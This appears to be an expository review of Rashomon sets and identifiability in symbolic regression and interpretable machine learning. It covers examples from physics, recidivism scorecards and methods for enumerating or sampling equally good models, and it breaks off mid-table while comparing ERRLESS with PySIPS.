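| Cause | Example among equations | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical: few or noisy data | 32 measurements of cosmic expansion with 20% errors | More data of the same kind |
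| Structural: the data cannot tell the models apart | An influence that nobody measured | A different kind of data, or a further assumption |
| Procedural: choices in the analysis | A limit on formula length that excludes the true law | A better search or a wider class of models |

The causes can occur together. For instance, Parikh notes that noise leads analysts to use simpler model classes, in which a larger share of models tends to be nearly optimal.

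A narrow measured range is a purely structural cause when one of the inputs never varies. If engineers measure drag only in air of one density, formulas that use the density, use its square, or leave it out all fit equally well, because a fitted constant absorbs the difference. A few tests at high altitude, where the air is thinner, would help distinguish these formulas, but any number of further tests in the same air would not.

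Correlated inputs are a milder case. Parikh gives the example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, where a model that relies on one predicts almost as well as a model that relies on the other. Only about 2% of the variance of either input is independent of the other, so telling the two models apart takes roughly 50 times as many measurements as it would with uncorrelated inputs. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the data cannot distinguish the models. An experimenter can often break the correlation by changing one input while holding the other fixed, but an astronomer usually cannot.

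Unmeasured variables are a bigger problem because they can leave the direction of influence undetermined. Observation may not reveal the direction even when every variable is measured. Suppose X and Z are correlated overall, but not among cases with the same value of Y. X may affect Y, which then affects Z, or Y may affect both X and Z. Parikh explains that these two structures can produce exactly the same observations, yet changing X would alter Z only in the first. If Y is not measured, we cannot even observe that the correlation depends on it.

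### Proxies

Scientists often measure a proxy, a quantity that goes along with the one they care about. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that observations of proxies are generally consistent with a whole class of mechanisms, however many observations there are. For example, suppose a sensor gives a reading r, and an outcome y equals r². If r is proportional to the underlying cause, y is proportional to the square of the cause. If r is proportional to the square root of the cause, y is proportional to the cause itself. Both accounts fit every reading, and only calibrating the sensor can decide between them. McCormick proves more generally that one can re-express the hidden causes on another scale, adjust the assumed measurement process to match, and get exactly the same distribution of data, with or without noise.

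If two mechanisms produce identical data but disagree about the effect of an intervention, any procedure that returns a single answer must be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Its answer depends only on the data, so the probability of each answer is the same under both mechanisms, and no answer is right for both.

McCormick's historical example is the theory that bad air causes epidemics. Foul smells, stagnant water and crowding predicted disease, and cleaning up cities improved health. But the same conditions also spread microbes, so researchers could not tell whether bad air or germs were the cause by collecting more observations of the same kind. They settled the question with evidence that separated the two, such as comparisons between water sources during cholera outbreaks and, later, experiments with isolated microbes.

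The paper also simulates Gregor Mendel's pea experiments. Hybrids of round yellow and wrinkled green peas produce four kinds of offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rule of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that treats shape and colour as independent coin flips, each giving the dominant trait with probability 3/4. The two rules make different predictions for a cross between the hybrids and pure wrinkled green plants. Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coin-flip rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

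McCormick trained 60 neural networks on the ordinary cross alone and 60 on several labeled crosses, then tested all of them on a cross between a round yellow and a wrinkled green plant. Among the networks with nearly the best accuracy in each group, the average disagreement was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second, where zero means identical predictions. Part of this difference arose because the second group had trained on crosses of that kind. This illustrates McCormick's point that the right additional data settle a question that more of the old data would not.

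McCormick accepts that simplicity often guides science well, but treats the idea that the simplest mechanism is probably right as an assumption that researchers should declare, along with the alternatives it rules out. The same applies to a ranking by description length. McCormick's larger worry is "narrative collapse", in which language models turn a set of compatible mechanisms into one fluent story. McCormick asks researchers who claim to have found a mechanism to state their assumptions and at least one test that could refute it, and to report the set if several mechanisms survive.

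### When a solution fixes its equation

Many physical laws are differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes. If u is a quantity that varies in space and time, such as the height of a water surface, then u_t is its rate of change in time, u_x is its slope in space, and u_xxx is its third derivative in space. To find the law, a program estimates u and its derivatives from the data, then searches for a formula F such that u_t = F(u, u_x, …).

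*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition under which only one formula F fits perfect data. Suppose u, u_x and the other inputs satisfy an extra relation H = 0 throughout the data, where H is a formula in the allowed class that is not zero everywhere. Then F + H fits exactly as well as F. If no such H exists, F is unique, because the difference between two fitting formulas would be such an H.

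Take u = exp(x − 3t). The slope of this function equals the function itself, so u_x − u = 0 everywhere. The data therefore satisfy both

u_t = −3u_x and u_t = −3u.

Under the first equation, a shape moves to the right at speed 3 without changing, while under the second it stays in place and decays. The two processes look identical for this exponential curve but different for a single hump.

Uniqueness also depends on which formulas the search allows. For u = sin(x + t), the only linear formula in u and u_x that fits is u_t = u_x. If the search allows polynomials, u_t = u_x + u² + u_x² − 1 also fits, because u² + u_x² = 1. If it allows every continuous function, the data determine the law only if the observed values of the formula's inputs come arbitrarily close to every possible combination, which never happens with real data. A wider search is more likely to include the true law, but also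 more likely to include other formulas that fit.

A preference for short equations can select the wrong one. The Korteweg–de Vries equation, u_t + 6uu_x + u_xxx = 0, describes waves in shallow water. One of its solutions is the soliton, a single hump that keeps its shape and travels at a speed c proportional to its height. Any shape that travels unchanged at speed c also satisfies the much shorter equation u_t = −cu_x. *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (2016) points out that a method favouring short equations would choose this one, and resolves the problem by adding a second soliton of a different height. The two solitons travel at different speeds, which the short equation does not allow.

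In *Rediscovering shallow water equations from experimental data*, Heinrich, Seth and colleagues (2025) pushed solitons by hand along a flume 2.6 metres long, filmed them and analysed all the videos together. Two different methods found the same four terms, three from the Korteweg–de Vries equation and a small fourth term containing a fifth derivative. The equations also predicted solitons that the researchers had held back for testing. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison allowed only spatial derivatives of the height and of its square.

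### Motion that explores too little

The same difficulty affects objects that repeat a regular motion. In suitable units, a weight on a spring with position x and velocity v has acceleration −x. Because energy is conserved, x² + v² stays constant as the weight oscillates. If that constant is 1, the formula −x(x² + v²) gives the same acceleration as −x throughout the motion. But if the weight is released from rest at x = 2, twice its previous maximum distance, the second formula predicts four times the initial acceleration of the first.

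*When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that if a system conserves some quantity, no single trajectory can determine its law among analytic functions, a broad class that includes polynomials, exponentials and sines. For some chaotic systems, a single trajectory can be enough. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with three variables, never repeats itself, and its path covers enough of the space of possible states that only one analytic law fits. Shumaylov and colleagues point out that the standard tests of equation-finding programs consist mostly of chaotic systems, so good results on them may not carry over to the steady, predictable machines that engineers build.

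The theorem is less discouraging for symbolic regression than it sounds, because its rivals include every analytic formula, however contrived. A false law for the spring can fit swings of several sizes only with extra terms that cancel on each of them. It therefore grows longer with every new swing and soon ranks below the true law by description length. The soliton is more worrying because its false law was shorter than the true one.

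Prior knowledge can also single out one equation. Shumaylov and colleagues show that a conservation law known in advance can narrow the candidates enough for a single trajectory to identify the equation. *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* describes a program that relies much more on theory. It assumes that its axioms are complete and consistent, so exactly one function for the quantity of interest follows from them. Researchers seldom have such axioms for an open scientific question.

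In principle, a researcher can test a dataset for ambiguity before trusting an equation fitted to it. For linear equations, the test puts the candidate terms in the columns of a table and checks whether some combination of the columns cancels out, which would mean that more than one equation fits the data. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) examines how noise affects this test. Noise spoils an exact cancellation, so even a little of it makes ambiguous data look unambiguous or leaves the result unclear. In the paper's simulations of linear equations, the test could confirm a unique equation until the noise level reached 0.1, but it could recognise an ambiguous one only up to 0.00001.

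## What has machine learning found about sets of equally good models?

Most machine-learning research on Rashomon sets uses tables in which each row describes a person or a loan, and the task is to predict one column from the others. Researchers favour models that people can read. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a leaf that gives a prediction. A scorecard adds up points for each answer and compares the total with a threshold. An additive model adds up one curve for each variable. Programs can now list every good decision tree for many tables, so much of the research described below uses complete sets.

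### Why a large set probably contains a simple model

Semenova and colleagues measure the size of a set by its Rashomon ratio:

Rashomon ratio = volume of the Rashomon set / volume of the whole class F.

If the class is finite and all its models count equally, this is the number of good models divided by the number of models. The ratio can be minute even when the set is huge. A tree either stops at once or asks one of p questions and continues with a smaller tree on each side, so the number of trees with at most d levels of questions is

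T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)², with T(0, p) = 1.

For four levels and 20 possible questions, this gives 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees, the figure quoted in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). If a hundred million of those trees were good, the ratio would be about 10⁻¹¹.

Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a model that is both simple and accurate. Their argument assumes that every model in a complex class has a simple model within some distance δ of it. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, meaning some model and everything within δ of it, then the simple model closest to the ball's centre is also in the set. If the set contains four such balls that do not overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

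For example, the quadratic 2 + 3x + 0.1x² stays within 0.0125 of the straight line 1.9875 + 3.1x between x = 0 and x = 1. If we accept every equation within 0.0125 of the quadratic on that interval, we also accept the line.

The conclusion is only probable because a large set can consist of scattered pieces, each too small to contain a ball. The set is also hard to measure directly. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking instead whether several standard methods reach similar accuracy on the same data without overfitting. If they do, the set may well be large, and it is worth starting the harder search for a simple or fair model.

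They also looked at what happens as the class grows, using deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials on 52 public datasets. In all 52, the error of the best model first fell while the ratio stayed about the same or rose, then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. They found that the class at the bend between these two stages was often a good choice for predicting new data.

### Noise

Breiman believed that accurate models usually had to be complex, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect makes the dilemma disappear on noisy data. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them. An analyst who notices this moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger share (the Rashomon ratio) is about equally good. Since simple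 models can approximate more complex ones, some very simple models will also do well. The Rashomon ratio rises in this account, but the number of good models may fall because the simpler class has fewer models.

Rudin's own example is a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the variables. Because the power engineers could discuss the simple model, they helped correct the data and refine the problem.

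Rudin warns that the effect may be weaker where there is little noise. For example, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and very large neural networks far outperform simple models on such problems. But low noise does not guarantee a single equation, as Nikuradse's precise pipe measurements showed.

### Which variables matter?

Analysts usually judge the importance of a variable from one fitted model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, judge it from the whole Rashomon set. They scramble the variable by swapping its values between records, so that the values no longer carry information about the outcome. A model's reliance on the variable is its error after scrambling divided by its error before. A reliance of 1 means the model gains nothing from the variable, and a reliance of 2 means scrambling the variable doubles the model's error.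 Fisher and colleagues call the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all the good models model class reliance.

They mention age and wealth as two overlapping predictors of promotion. Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.98, and a promotion score equals their average plus noise with variance 0.5. Three simple models then perform as follows.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Error with age scrambled | Reliance on age | Reliance on wealth |
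|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.51 | 2.49 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Wealth | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |

With a tolerance of 2%, all three models are in the set. Age is essential to one of them and unused by another, so an analyst who saw only one model could draw either conclusion. The range for age, from about 1 to 4.9, shows that the data do not determine how important age is.

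Fisher and colleagues also define a stricter measure, which scrambles a variable only among records that match on the others. If we scramble age only among people of equal wealth, the age model's reliance on age falls from 4.9 to about 1.08, because wealth provides nearly all the information that age contributes to the prediction.

Their main application is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they studied models that predict the score itself, using the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They allowed models about 10% more error than a reference model. Across the models that met this limit, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and the type of charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The reference model's reliance on race and sex was 1.09, which doesn't show how much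 more another good model could rely on them.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex have at most a modest role in the COMPAS score. Their conclusion depends on the class of models containing a good one that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, directly or through related variables. In their simulations, intervals based on the range remained reliable when they fitted linear models to moderately curved data, but not to strongly curved data.

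### Listing every good tree

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART, his own program from 1984, which chooses one question at a time by rules of thumb. CART may miss better trees.

In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) were the first to list all the good trees for real datasets. Their program, TreeFARMS, scores a tree by the share of records it gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each leaf. It keeps every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. After finding the best tree, it grows others from the top and abandons a partial tree as soon as no completion could meet the limit.

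Suppose the best score is 0.20, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, so the limit is 0.22. A partial tree has four leaves, and the leaves that the program will not split further already misclassify 19% of all records. Even if the rest of the tree made no errors, the score would be at least 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, which is over the limit. The program can therefore discard this tree and every tree that could grow from it. It can often discard trees even earlier by counting unavoidable errors. If two records have identical answers but different outcomes, every tree gets at least one of them wrong.

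The sizes below are calculated from the run times and the number of trees found per second. The tolerance was 15% for the voting records and 10% for the other datasets.

| Data | Records | Yes-or-no variables | Trees in the set | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons for expensive restaurants | 1,417 | 15 | about 440 million | 5 minutes |
| Monk2, a standard test problem | 169 | 11 | about 106 million | 46 seconds |
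| COMPAS records | 6,907 | 12 | about 265,000 | 3 seconds |
| Credit risk | 10,459 | 17 | about 81,000 | 64 minutes |
| Votes in the US Congress | 435 | 32 | 1 | 17 seconds |

Large sets are common here, though the voting records are an exception. Set size also depends heavily on the settings. With half the leaf penalty and a tolerance of 15%, the COMPAS set grows to about 10¹² trees.

These counts overstate the variety, because two trees with the same questions in a different order can sort people into the same groups. Such trees are like algebraic rewritings of one equation. Some of the variety is real, though, since the ten best trees for Monk2 differ widely in structure.

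A complete list also lets researchers check how much of a set other methods find. Xin and colleagues ran several of these methods on Monk2 for the same 46 seconds. One that samples trees according to their posterior probability found 488 distinct trees, and others found about 20,000. Most of these trees were not good enough to belong to the set, and the samples covered little of it.

TreeFARMS needs too much memory for many larger tables. Heile and colleagues designed a faster program, PRAXIS, that does not guarantee finding every good tree. For each possible split of the records, PRAXIS quickly builds one good tree on each side. If the two trees together exceed the limit, it drops the split. Otherwise it searches both sides in detail, and when it finds a better tree on one side, it relaxes the limit on the other. TreeFARMS drops a split only when it can prove that no way of completing the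 tree would be good enough. PRAXIS drops far more splits, so it can miss some good trees.

Heile and colleagues compared the two programs with SORTeD, which also finds the complete set, and allowed each program up to 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data | Records | Yes-or-no variables | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 65 seconds | 7 seconds |
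| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Customers who leave a company | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | did not finish | 34 hours |
| Particle collisions | 11 million | 84 | 40 minutes | did not finish | did not finish |

On 22 tables for which the complete set was known, PRAXIS recovered on average between 98.4% and 100% of the trees, depending on the table and the leaf penalty. Every tree it returns can be checked against the limit, so the only risk is that it misses some. Nobody knows the recovery rate for the particle collisions, because no program has produced the full list. The missing trees are probably not random, since PRAXIS is most likely to miss those that begin with an unpromising question and become accurate only several questions later.

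### Conflicting predictions about one person

Two models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about a particular person. Suppose each misclassifies 35% of people. If they make the same errors, they always agree. If their errors are unrelated, exactly one of them is wrong for about 46% of people (2 × 0.35 × 0.65), so they agree on only about 54%.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measures how much similarly accurate models disagree about a real decision. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative scorecards with similar accuracy from records of 17,542 releases, then tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

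Two scorecards drawn at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people, but for the others, more than 550 people, the prediction depended on which scorecard the prison used. The points given for the same factor varied widely between scorecards. They still agreed so often because they mostly made the same errors, and they disagreed mostly about people whose scores were near the threshold.

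The 78 scorecards are a subset of the Rashomon set. Singh and Castillo kept only those with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and they required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score. They suggest that these restrictions may have increased the agreement. Earlier studies without such restrictions, some using COMPAS data, often found much more conflict.

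To resolve the remaining conflicts, they propose giving each person their lowest score from the 78 scorecards, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. They compare this rule with single scorecards built without requiring similar error rates across groups.

| Result on the 2019 releases | Average single scorecard | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64.6% | 71.2% |
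| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders missed | 17.0% | 31.1% |

Accuracy rises in large part because 71% of the people in the test did not reoffend, so a rule that labels fewer people as reoffenders tends to be right more often. The average of the accuracies for reoffenders and non-reoffenders barely changes, from 70.0% to 70.6%. The rule mainly shifts the risk from uncertain predictions from prisoners to the public. Singh and Castillo defend this as fair for a punitive decision, which is a legal and moral judgement that does not follow from the scorecards' equal accuracy.

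### What carries over to equations

Researchers looking for equations can also examine a property across the whole set instead of in one model, as Desmond did for the behaviour of galaxies at low accelerations. Measuring how much the models rely on a variable is less useful, because the candidate laws often share the same one or two variables and differ only in form. As in the comparison on Monk2, a program that returns a few dozen good formulas may have found only a tiny part of the set.

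The method TreeFARMS uses to discard trees does not transfer so easily to equations. It relies on the fact that a finished leaf's errors stay the same whatever happens in the rest of the tree. Part of a formula has no fixed error, because a later term can correct it, so listing equations requires other methods.

The argument for simple models carries over to prediction within the measured range, but it gives no reason to think that the simple model is the true law or that it will work outside that range. For example, the short equation that fits a single soliton is the wrong law of water waves. A scorecard is usually applied to people much like those in the records, whereas physicists often want to apply a law far beyond their data.

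Whether it helps to have many equally good models depends mainly on what the model is for. A scorecard that predicts reoffending is not meant to be a law of human behavior, so an institution with 78 similarly accurate scorecards can choose the fairest or the easiest to explain and lose little accuracy. Xin and colleagues therefore want programs to find all the good models and let the user choose. An engineer who needs a short formula to replace a slow simulation can also benefit from the choice. But the choice is a problem for a physicist who wants to know why stars in the outskirts of galaxies accelerate as they do. Formulas that imply incompatible mechanisms cannot all be true, and a formula's convenience is not evidence that it is the right one.

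## How can a program find all the equations that fit?

A program cannot safely discard a half-built formula as it can a half-built decision tree, so researchers who want the whole set of equations either try every short formula or sample formulas in proportion to their posterior probability. Ordinary equation-finding programs instead evolve a population of formulas towards a few good ones, and can miss even the best one.

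### Trying every formula

Bartlett and colleagues wrote Exhaustive Symbolic Regression (ESR), a program that generates every formula up to a chosen number of nodes. It begins with empty tree shapes, in which each position is reserved for a variable or constant, an operator with one argument, or an operator with two. For four nodes, there are 81 ways to list these three types, but only four make a complete tree. The program then fills each valid shape with every permitted combination of symbols.

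For the expansion of the universe, the symbols were x, an adjustable constant, the reciprocal, and five operators with two arguments (+, −, ×, ÷ and power). The top of a tree with k nodes is either a reciprocal, with k − 1 nodes below it, or one of the five operators, with k − 1 nodes shared between two branches. The number of trees is therefore

T(k) = T(k − 1) + 5 × [T(1)T(k − 2) + T(2)T(k − 3) + … + T(k − 2)T(1)], with T(1) = 2.

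This gives 22 trees with three nodes, 522 with five and 3.4 million with ten. The total for all sizes up to ten is 4.1 million. Bartlett and colleagues report 5.2 million, presumably because ESR also adds versions with whole numbers, such as 2x for x + x.

| Stage, up to ten nodes | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible lists of symbols (the paper's estimate) | about 168 million |
| Valid trees | 5.2 million |
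| Distinct equations after merging rewritings | 134,234 |
| Distinct equations with constants to fit | 119,861 |

The first figure looks too low, since filling ten places from eight symbols already gives over a billion lists. But the program never has to go through them.

ESR next fits the constants of each distinct equation. It starts from random values and adjusts them until the fit stops improving. Because the likelihood can have several peaks, ESR makes up to 30 attempts from different starting points, and stops early when five of them nearly agree. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca point out that the usual error bars on the constants describe only the peak that the program reached and don't show whether there is a higher one elsewhere. Finally, ESR transfers the fitted constants to all the rewritings of the equation, computes a description length for each and ranks them.

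The result is a complete ranking, which gives the Rashomon set for any tolerance. An analyst can also change the prior and re-rank the equations without repeating the search. The ranking is complete only for the chosen operators and number of nodes, and it assumes that the program has found the best constants. This assumption seems fairly safe for short formulas. Among the 100 leading equations for the chronometers, only 1.7% of repeated fits gave a clearly different answer. *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026) still describes this brute-force method as the only one that guarantees the best formula up to a given complexity.

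### The cost of completeness

Desmond estimates that a typical run up to ten nodes takes about 200 CPU-hours (hours of work by one processor core). The runs in *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* took about 700. Faster computers help little because, by the recursion above, there are about 280 times as many trees with thirteen nodes as with ten. The published applications have used only one input variable, and a second would multiply the number of ten-node trees by about seven.

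Desmond announced a second version of ESR in 2025. It would search equations of up to about thirteen nodes, handle several variables, and replace fitted constants with whole numbers or constants such as π where that shortens the description. In early December 2026, *Welcome to ESR's documentation!* by Bartlett and Desmond still described a Python package and did not mention the new version, so they had probably not released it.

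Bartlett and colleagues suggest that if the best description length reaches a minimum below ten nodes and then rises, longer formulas are unlikely to do better. The 2026 study of galaxies contains a counterexample. In one of its two datasets on galaxy masses, the best formula with up to ten nodes had nine, and the best with exactly ten was 9 nats worse. Yet a version of a formula that astronomers had already proposed, with 23 nodes and seven constants, was about 200 nats better than both. A complete list of short formulas can therefore leave out the best description of the data, even when the best description length has started to rise by ten nodes.

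Other systematic searches reach longer formulas by giving up completeness. The program in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) first looks for useful combinations of the inputs, then searches again with the most promising ones as new variables, so a combination such as x₁x₂ counts as a single symbol. But it follows up only the top few combinations and keeps only the Pareto front, so it discards the runners-up that a Rashomon set should contain.

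### What an evolutionary search can miss

The most common method, the genetic algorithm, imitates natural selection. In Desmond's description, the program creates a population of random formulas, measures how well each fits and removes the worst. It makes new formulas from the survivors by mutation, which changes part of a formula, and crossover, which swaps branches between two formulas. It repeats this until it finds a formula that is accurate enough or runs out of time. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, which evolves several populations and alternates between changing formulas, simplifying them and fitting their constants.

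This process favours formulas that resemble earlier successes. But a small change can completely alter a formula's behaviour. Replacing one multiplication sign with a plus sign turns θ₁θ₀^(x · x), which is a bell curve when θ₀ is below 1, into θ₁θ₀^(x + x), a plain exponential. Most formulas similar to a good one can therefore fit poorly, and the population may never reach the good one. When the scores stop improving, the user cannot tell whether the program has found the best formula or is stuck. The probability of failure depends on the program's settings and the data, and nobody knows it in advance.

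A simple benchmark shows that the problem is real. Bartlett and colleagues, and later Desmond, gave several programs 100,000 noise-free points from a one-variable formula.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| ESR | The generating formula, with 7 nodes |
| Operon | The generating formula with superfluous constants, 11 nodes |
| DataModeler | A close fit by a much longer formula of a different form |
| PySR, FFX, QLattice | Approximations only |

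ESR's best seven-node formula was θ₁θ₀^(x²), with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989. These values match 1/√e and 1/√(2π), so the formula is the standard normal distribution. PySR and DataModeler did not fail for lack of time. Each had 240 CPU-hours, compared with the roughly 150 ESR needed, and gave the same results at 120 CPU-hours as at 240.

This test shows that a good program can converge on the wrong formula even without noise, but not how often evolutionary programs fail in general. ESR's developers ran it, and a seven-node formula in one variable suits their program. On the real chronometer data, PySR found the most accurate formulas with up to six nodes, but ESR found some with seven to ten nodes that fitted up to 2 nats better.

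A program that can miss the most accurate formula at a given size can also miss formulas that fit almost as well. PySR also discards the formulas it finds that are not on the Pareto front. Its final output is therefore a poor guide to the size of the Rashomon set, even when it includes the best formula.

### Wandering from formula to formula

Sampling is an alternative when there are too many formulas to list. The Bayesian machine scientist, the program behind the pipe and mobility results, holds one formula at a time and repeatedly proposes a change to it. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues give an example of each kind of change, starting from θ₀x₁:

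- changing an operation or a variable, which can give θ₀ + x₁;
- adding a term, which can give θ₀x₁ + x₂;
- replacing a block of the tree, which can give θ₀ exp(x₂).

The program then uses the Metropolis rule to decide whether to accept the change. If the new formula has a shorter description length, the program moves to it. If the description is longer by ΔL nats, the program moves with probability exp(−ΔL) and otherwise keeps the current formula. The program can therefore leave a formula that has no better neighbour, whereas an evolutionary search that accepts only improvements would stop at the first one it reached.

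The rule also makes the program visit formulas in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Suppose formula A is 3 nats shorter than formula B, and the program proposes the move from A to B as often as the reverse. It always accepts a move from B to A but accepts a move from A to B only one time in 20. In the long run the moves in the two directions must balance, a condition called detailed balance, so the program spends 20 times as long on A as on B. This ratio matches the posterior odds for a gap of 3 nats. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) notes that the moves of the Bayesian machine scientist satisfy detailed balance but PySR's mutations do not. We therefore can't reliably infer a formula's probability from how often it turns up in PySR's population.

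Detailed balance guarantees the right proportions only in an infinitely long run. In a finite run, the program finds improbable members of the set slowly. With the description lengths from the chronometer study, a sampler would visit θ₀x² about 1,240 times for every visit to the Friedmann equation. If θ₀x² held a tenth of the total probability, the program would need on average about 12,400 independent draws to find the Friedmann equation once. A real run would take longer because successive formulas differ by at most one change, so the draws are not independent. Sampling is therefore good for showing how the leading forms share the probability, but much less good for listing every equation within a wide tolerance.

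If two good formulas have very different trees, the program may have to pass through many bad formulas to get from one to the other. It rarely accepts such moves, so it can spend a whole run on variants of one formula. A common remedy is to run several copies of the program at once and let them exchange formulas. In some copies, the differences in description length are scaled down so that the program accepts worse formulas more often.

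### Moving a whole population

Bomarito and Leser (2025), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, take a different route. Their program, PySIPS, uses sequential Monte Carlo, a method that moves a population of samples gradually from the prior to the posterior. It scores each formula by q, an estimate of the probability that the formula gives to the data, and aims at a series of distributions

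prior × q^φ,

where φ rises from 0 to 1. At φ = 0 the data have no influence, and at φ = 1 they have their full influence. PySIPS starts with 2,000 random formulas of equal weight and then repeats four steps:

1. It raises φ a little, by an amount that leaves most formulas with a useful weight.
2. It multiplies the weight of each formula by q raised to the increase in φ, so that formulas that fit well gain weight.
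3. It draws a new population of 2,000 according to these weights. Good formulas may appear several times and bad ones disappear.
4. It restores variety by ten rounds of mutation and crossover. A new formula replaces its parent with probability (q_new / q_old)^φ, or always if it scores better.

The fourth step resembles genetic programming, and Bomarito and Leser compare the two directly. In the version they chose, a new formula replaces its parent only if it fits at least as well. In PySIPS, a formula that scores 3 nats worse still has a 74% chance of replacing its parent when φ is 0.1, and a 5% chance when φ is 1. The population therefore explores widely at first and narrows gradually. The program can also work on all 2,000 formulas in parallel, whereas a single chain must take its steps one after another.

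In a demonstration, Bomarito and Leser gave PySIPS 25 noisy points from a bell curve but allowed it only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it could not produce the true formula. The final formulas agreed over most of the range and split into groups elsewhere. They also report that PySIPS handled noisy benchmark data better than standard genetic programming did.

PySIPS has a weaker guarantee than the Bayesian machine scientist. Its mutations and crossovers do not satisfy detailed balance, because the program may propose a change more often than its reverse. Bomarito and Leser argue that this matters less in their method, since the weights have already brought the population close to the target distribution and the random changes mainly add variety. The frequencies of formulas in the final population are therefore approximate. The population can also hold at most 2,000 different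 formulas, far fewer than some of the sets of decision trees contain.

PySIPS also uses a different score from the description length. It estimates q as

q = γ^(p/2) × (highest likelihood)^(1 − γ), with γ = 1/√N,

where p is the number of constants and N the number of data points. For 25 points, γ is 0.2, so each constant costs 0.8 nats and an advantage of 5 nats in fit counts as 4. In their experiments, Bomarito and Leser gave every form the same prior probability, so a long formula paid no penalty for its length. With the same data, PySIPS and ESR would therefore produce different sets even if both worked perfectly.

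### Training a network to draw formulas

The samplers described so far search by trial and error, using hand-written moves. In *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to produce formulas with the right probabilities. Their program, ERRLESS, writes a formula one symbol at a time, placing each operator after its arguments. At every step the network gives a probability for each possible next symbol, and at the end it also draws values for the constants and the noise. In reinforcement learning, such probabilities for the next action are called a policy, and training adjusts the policy to earn a higher reward.

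The reward R for a formula is the logarithm of its prior probability plus the logarithm of the likelihood. The posterior probability is therefore proportional to exp(R). If training simply maximised the average reward, the best policy would be to write the formula with the highest reward every time. ERRLESS adds the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The program maximises

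J = average of R(f) + entropy = Σ π(f) × [R(f) − log π(f)],

where π(f) is the probability that the policy writes formula f. Three formulas with rewards of 0, −1 and −3 show the effect.

| Probabilities of the three formulas | Average reward | Entropy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.33 | 1.10 | −0.23 |
| 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 | −0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The last row is the posterior, and no other choice of probabilities gives a higher J. To see why, write Z for the sum of exp(R) over all formulas, so that the posterior is P(f) = exp(R(f))/Z. Then R(f) = log P(f) + log Z, and

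J = log Z − Σ π(f) × log[π(f)/P(f)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since log Z does not depend on the policy, J is highest when the policy draws each formula with its posterior probability.

A policy can come close to this maximum and still miss much of the set. Suppose it draws some formulas in the right proportions but never draws the others. The divergence is then −log S, where S is the total posterior probability of the formulas it does draw. Missing half of the probability lowers J by only 0.69 nats. Nobody knows log Z for a realistic class of formulas, so nobody can tell how far J is below the maximum. ERRLESS reduces the risk by taking some random steps during training and by reusing formulas from earlier rounds, but neither guarantees that the policy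 covers the whole posterior.

### How well do the learned samplers work?

Boussif and colleagues compared ERRLESS with PySIPS on seven short formulas, with 20 noisy training points for each. They sampled up to 1,000 formulas from each program and tested their predictions on 100 points, some of them outside the training range.

| Measure | ERRLESS better | PySIPS better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the average prediction | 7 of 7 | 0 |
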